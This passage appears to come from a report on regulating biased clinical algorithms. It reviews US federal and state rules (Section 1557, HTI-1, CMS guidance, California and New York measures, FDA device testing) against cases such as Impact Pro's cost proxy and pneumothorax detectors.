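Obermeyer asked the Senate to require developers to disclose when their algorithms predict cost. He also asked it to require independent testing of these algorithms on data the developer has never seen, both overall and for each legally protected group.

The labelling rule would probably have done more than outside testing to address the bias in Impact Pro. An outside test measures how accurately an algorithm predicts its stated target, and a score openly sold as a cost forecast would have passed. A label stating that the score predicts cost would at least have given buyers a reason to compare it with patients' health.

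Obermeyer also wanted CMS to use its buying power. It would announce in advance what it would pay to run a particular kind of algorithm on a patient, based on the health gained and the costs avoided. It would pay only for products that met targets for accuracy and fairness in an outside test. This would reward companies for predicting something useful to patients, which a ban on bad algorithms would not do. Obermeyer disclosed that he has an interest in outside testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which tests developers' algorithms on its own patient data. The testing service is free, and charities fund it.

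### Federal and state rules

In May 2024 the federal health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper checklists to neural networks. It also requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. Both duties were due to begin in May 2025.

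Searching for tools by their inputs is a poor way to find a biased proxy. Impact Pro did not use race, so a hospital would have had to list it only because it used age and sex. Without those two inputs, the search would have missed it, even though its score could have been just as biased against Black patients. The general ban would still have applied. The rule does even less for untreated pneumothorax patients, because having no chest drain is not a protected characteristic.

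For some protected groups there is also little evidence to act on. Mark Sendak of Duke University told the Senate Finance Committee that almost no studies had looked for bias against disabled people in the algorithms that hospitals use.

Another federal rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health record software. As issued, it required makers of certified record systems, starting in January 2025, to show users how the predictive tools they supply work, including what each tool predicts, what data it was trained on and how the developer checked it for fairness. A doctor who could see that a risk score predicts cost would be better placed to question it. But the requirement applied only to tools supplied by the record company, so it would not necessarily have covered a separate product like Impact Pro. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. This section describes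 both rules as first issued, so anyone relying on them should check the current text.

CMS has concentrated on private Medicare plans, which have used algorithms to help decide when to stop paying for care. In early 2024 it told the plans to make sure, before using a tool, that it would not create or worsen bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. It also required a medical professional to review decisions made with the help of AI. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, told senators that the value of this review depends on what the reviewer does. At one insurer that used a simpler algorithm to deny care, the human review took an average of 1.2 seconds. Optum's argument that doctors have the final say likewise depends on what the doctors do.

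State measures have mostly dealt with other decisions too. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, and limits how the insurer can use AI in that decision. In July 2024, New York told insurers to check that AI and outside data did not lead to unfair discrimination in whom they insure or what they charge, and to look for a less biased alternative if one group was disproportionately affected, as Newsday reported. A care management score instead ranks people for an extra service, and a patient who ranks too low gets no refusal letter and has nothing to appeal.

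In August 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives how they were dealing with racial bias in the commercial decision tools they used. He also asked for a list of those tools. Making such a list is the first step in the Playbook.

Anyone applying New York's test for insurers to a score like Impact Pro would also need to be careful, because Impact Pro selected a larger share of Black patients than of White patients despite its bias against Black patients.

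### Software that reads X-rays

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates X-ray software as a medical device. One of its regulations covers software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, as many pneumothorax detectors do. It requires the test data to include enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance in each one, not only the overall average. These subsets can be defined, for example, by associated diseases, by factors that could distort the result, or by how the image was taken.

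A chest drain clearly fits that description, so an FDA reviewer could use the regulation to ask for separate results on patients without one. But the regulation does not name the drain or any other particular subset, so a hidden subclass gets tested only if the company or the reviewer thinks of it. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want radiology societies to write lists that would fill this gap.

Hospitals see much less information about AI devices than the FDA does. By May 2025 the agency had authorised 1,247 devices that use AI, 523 of them in the previous two years, according to Bissoto and colleagues. The review they cite found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of devices, on age groups for fewer than 19%, and on patients' social or economic circumstances for fewer than 1%.

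These figures measure disclosure, and some companies may have run tests they did not publish. But a hospital can't use results it hasn't seen to choose the safer of two products. Better reporting of race and age would not reliably reveal a problem like the missing drains.

Any list written in advance will miss some subclasses, as happened with the hips with Paget's disease. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon therefore also want specialists to keep reviewing a device's errors after hospitals start using it. When a reviewer finds a new kind of case that the software misses, that kind of case would go on the shared list, and the next company to seek approval would have to test for it.
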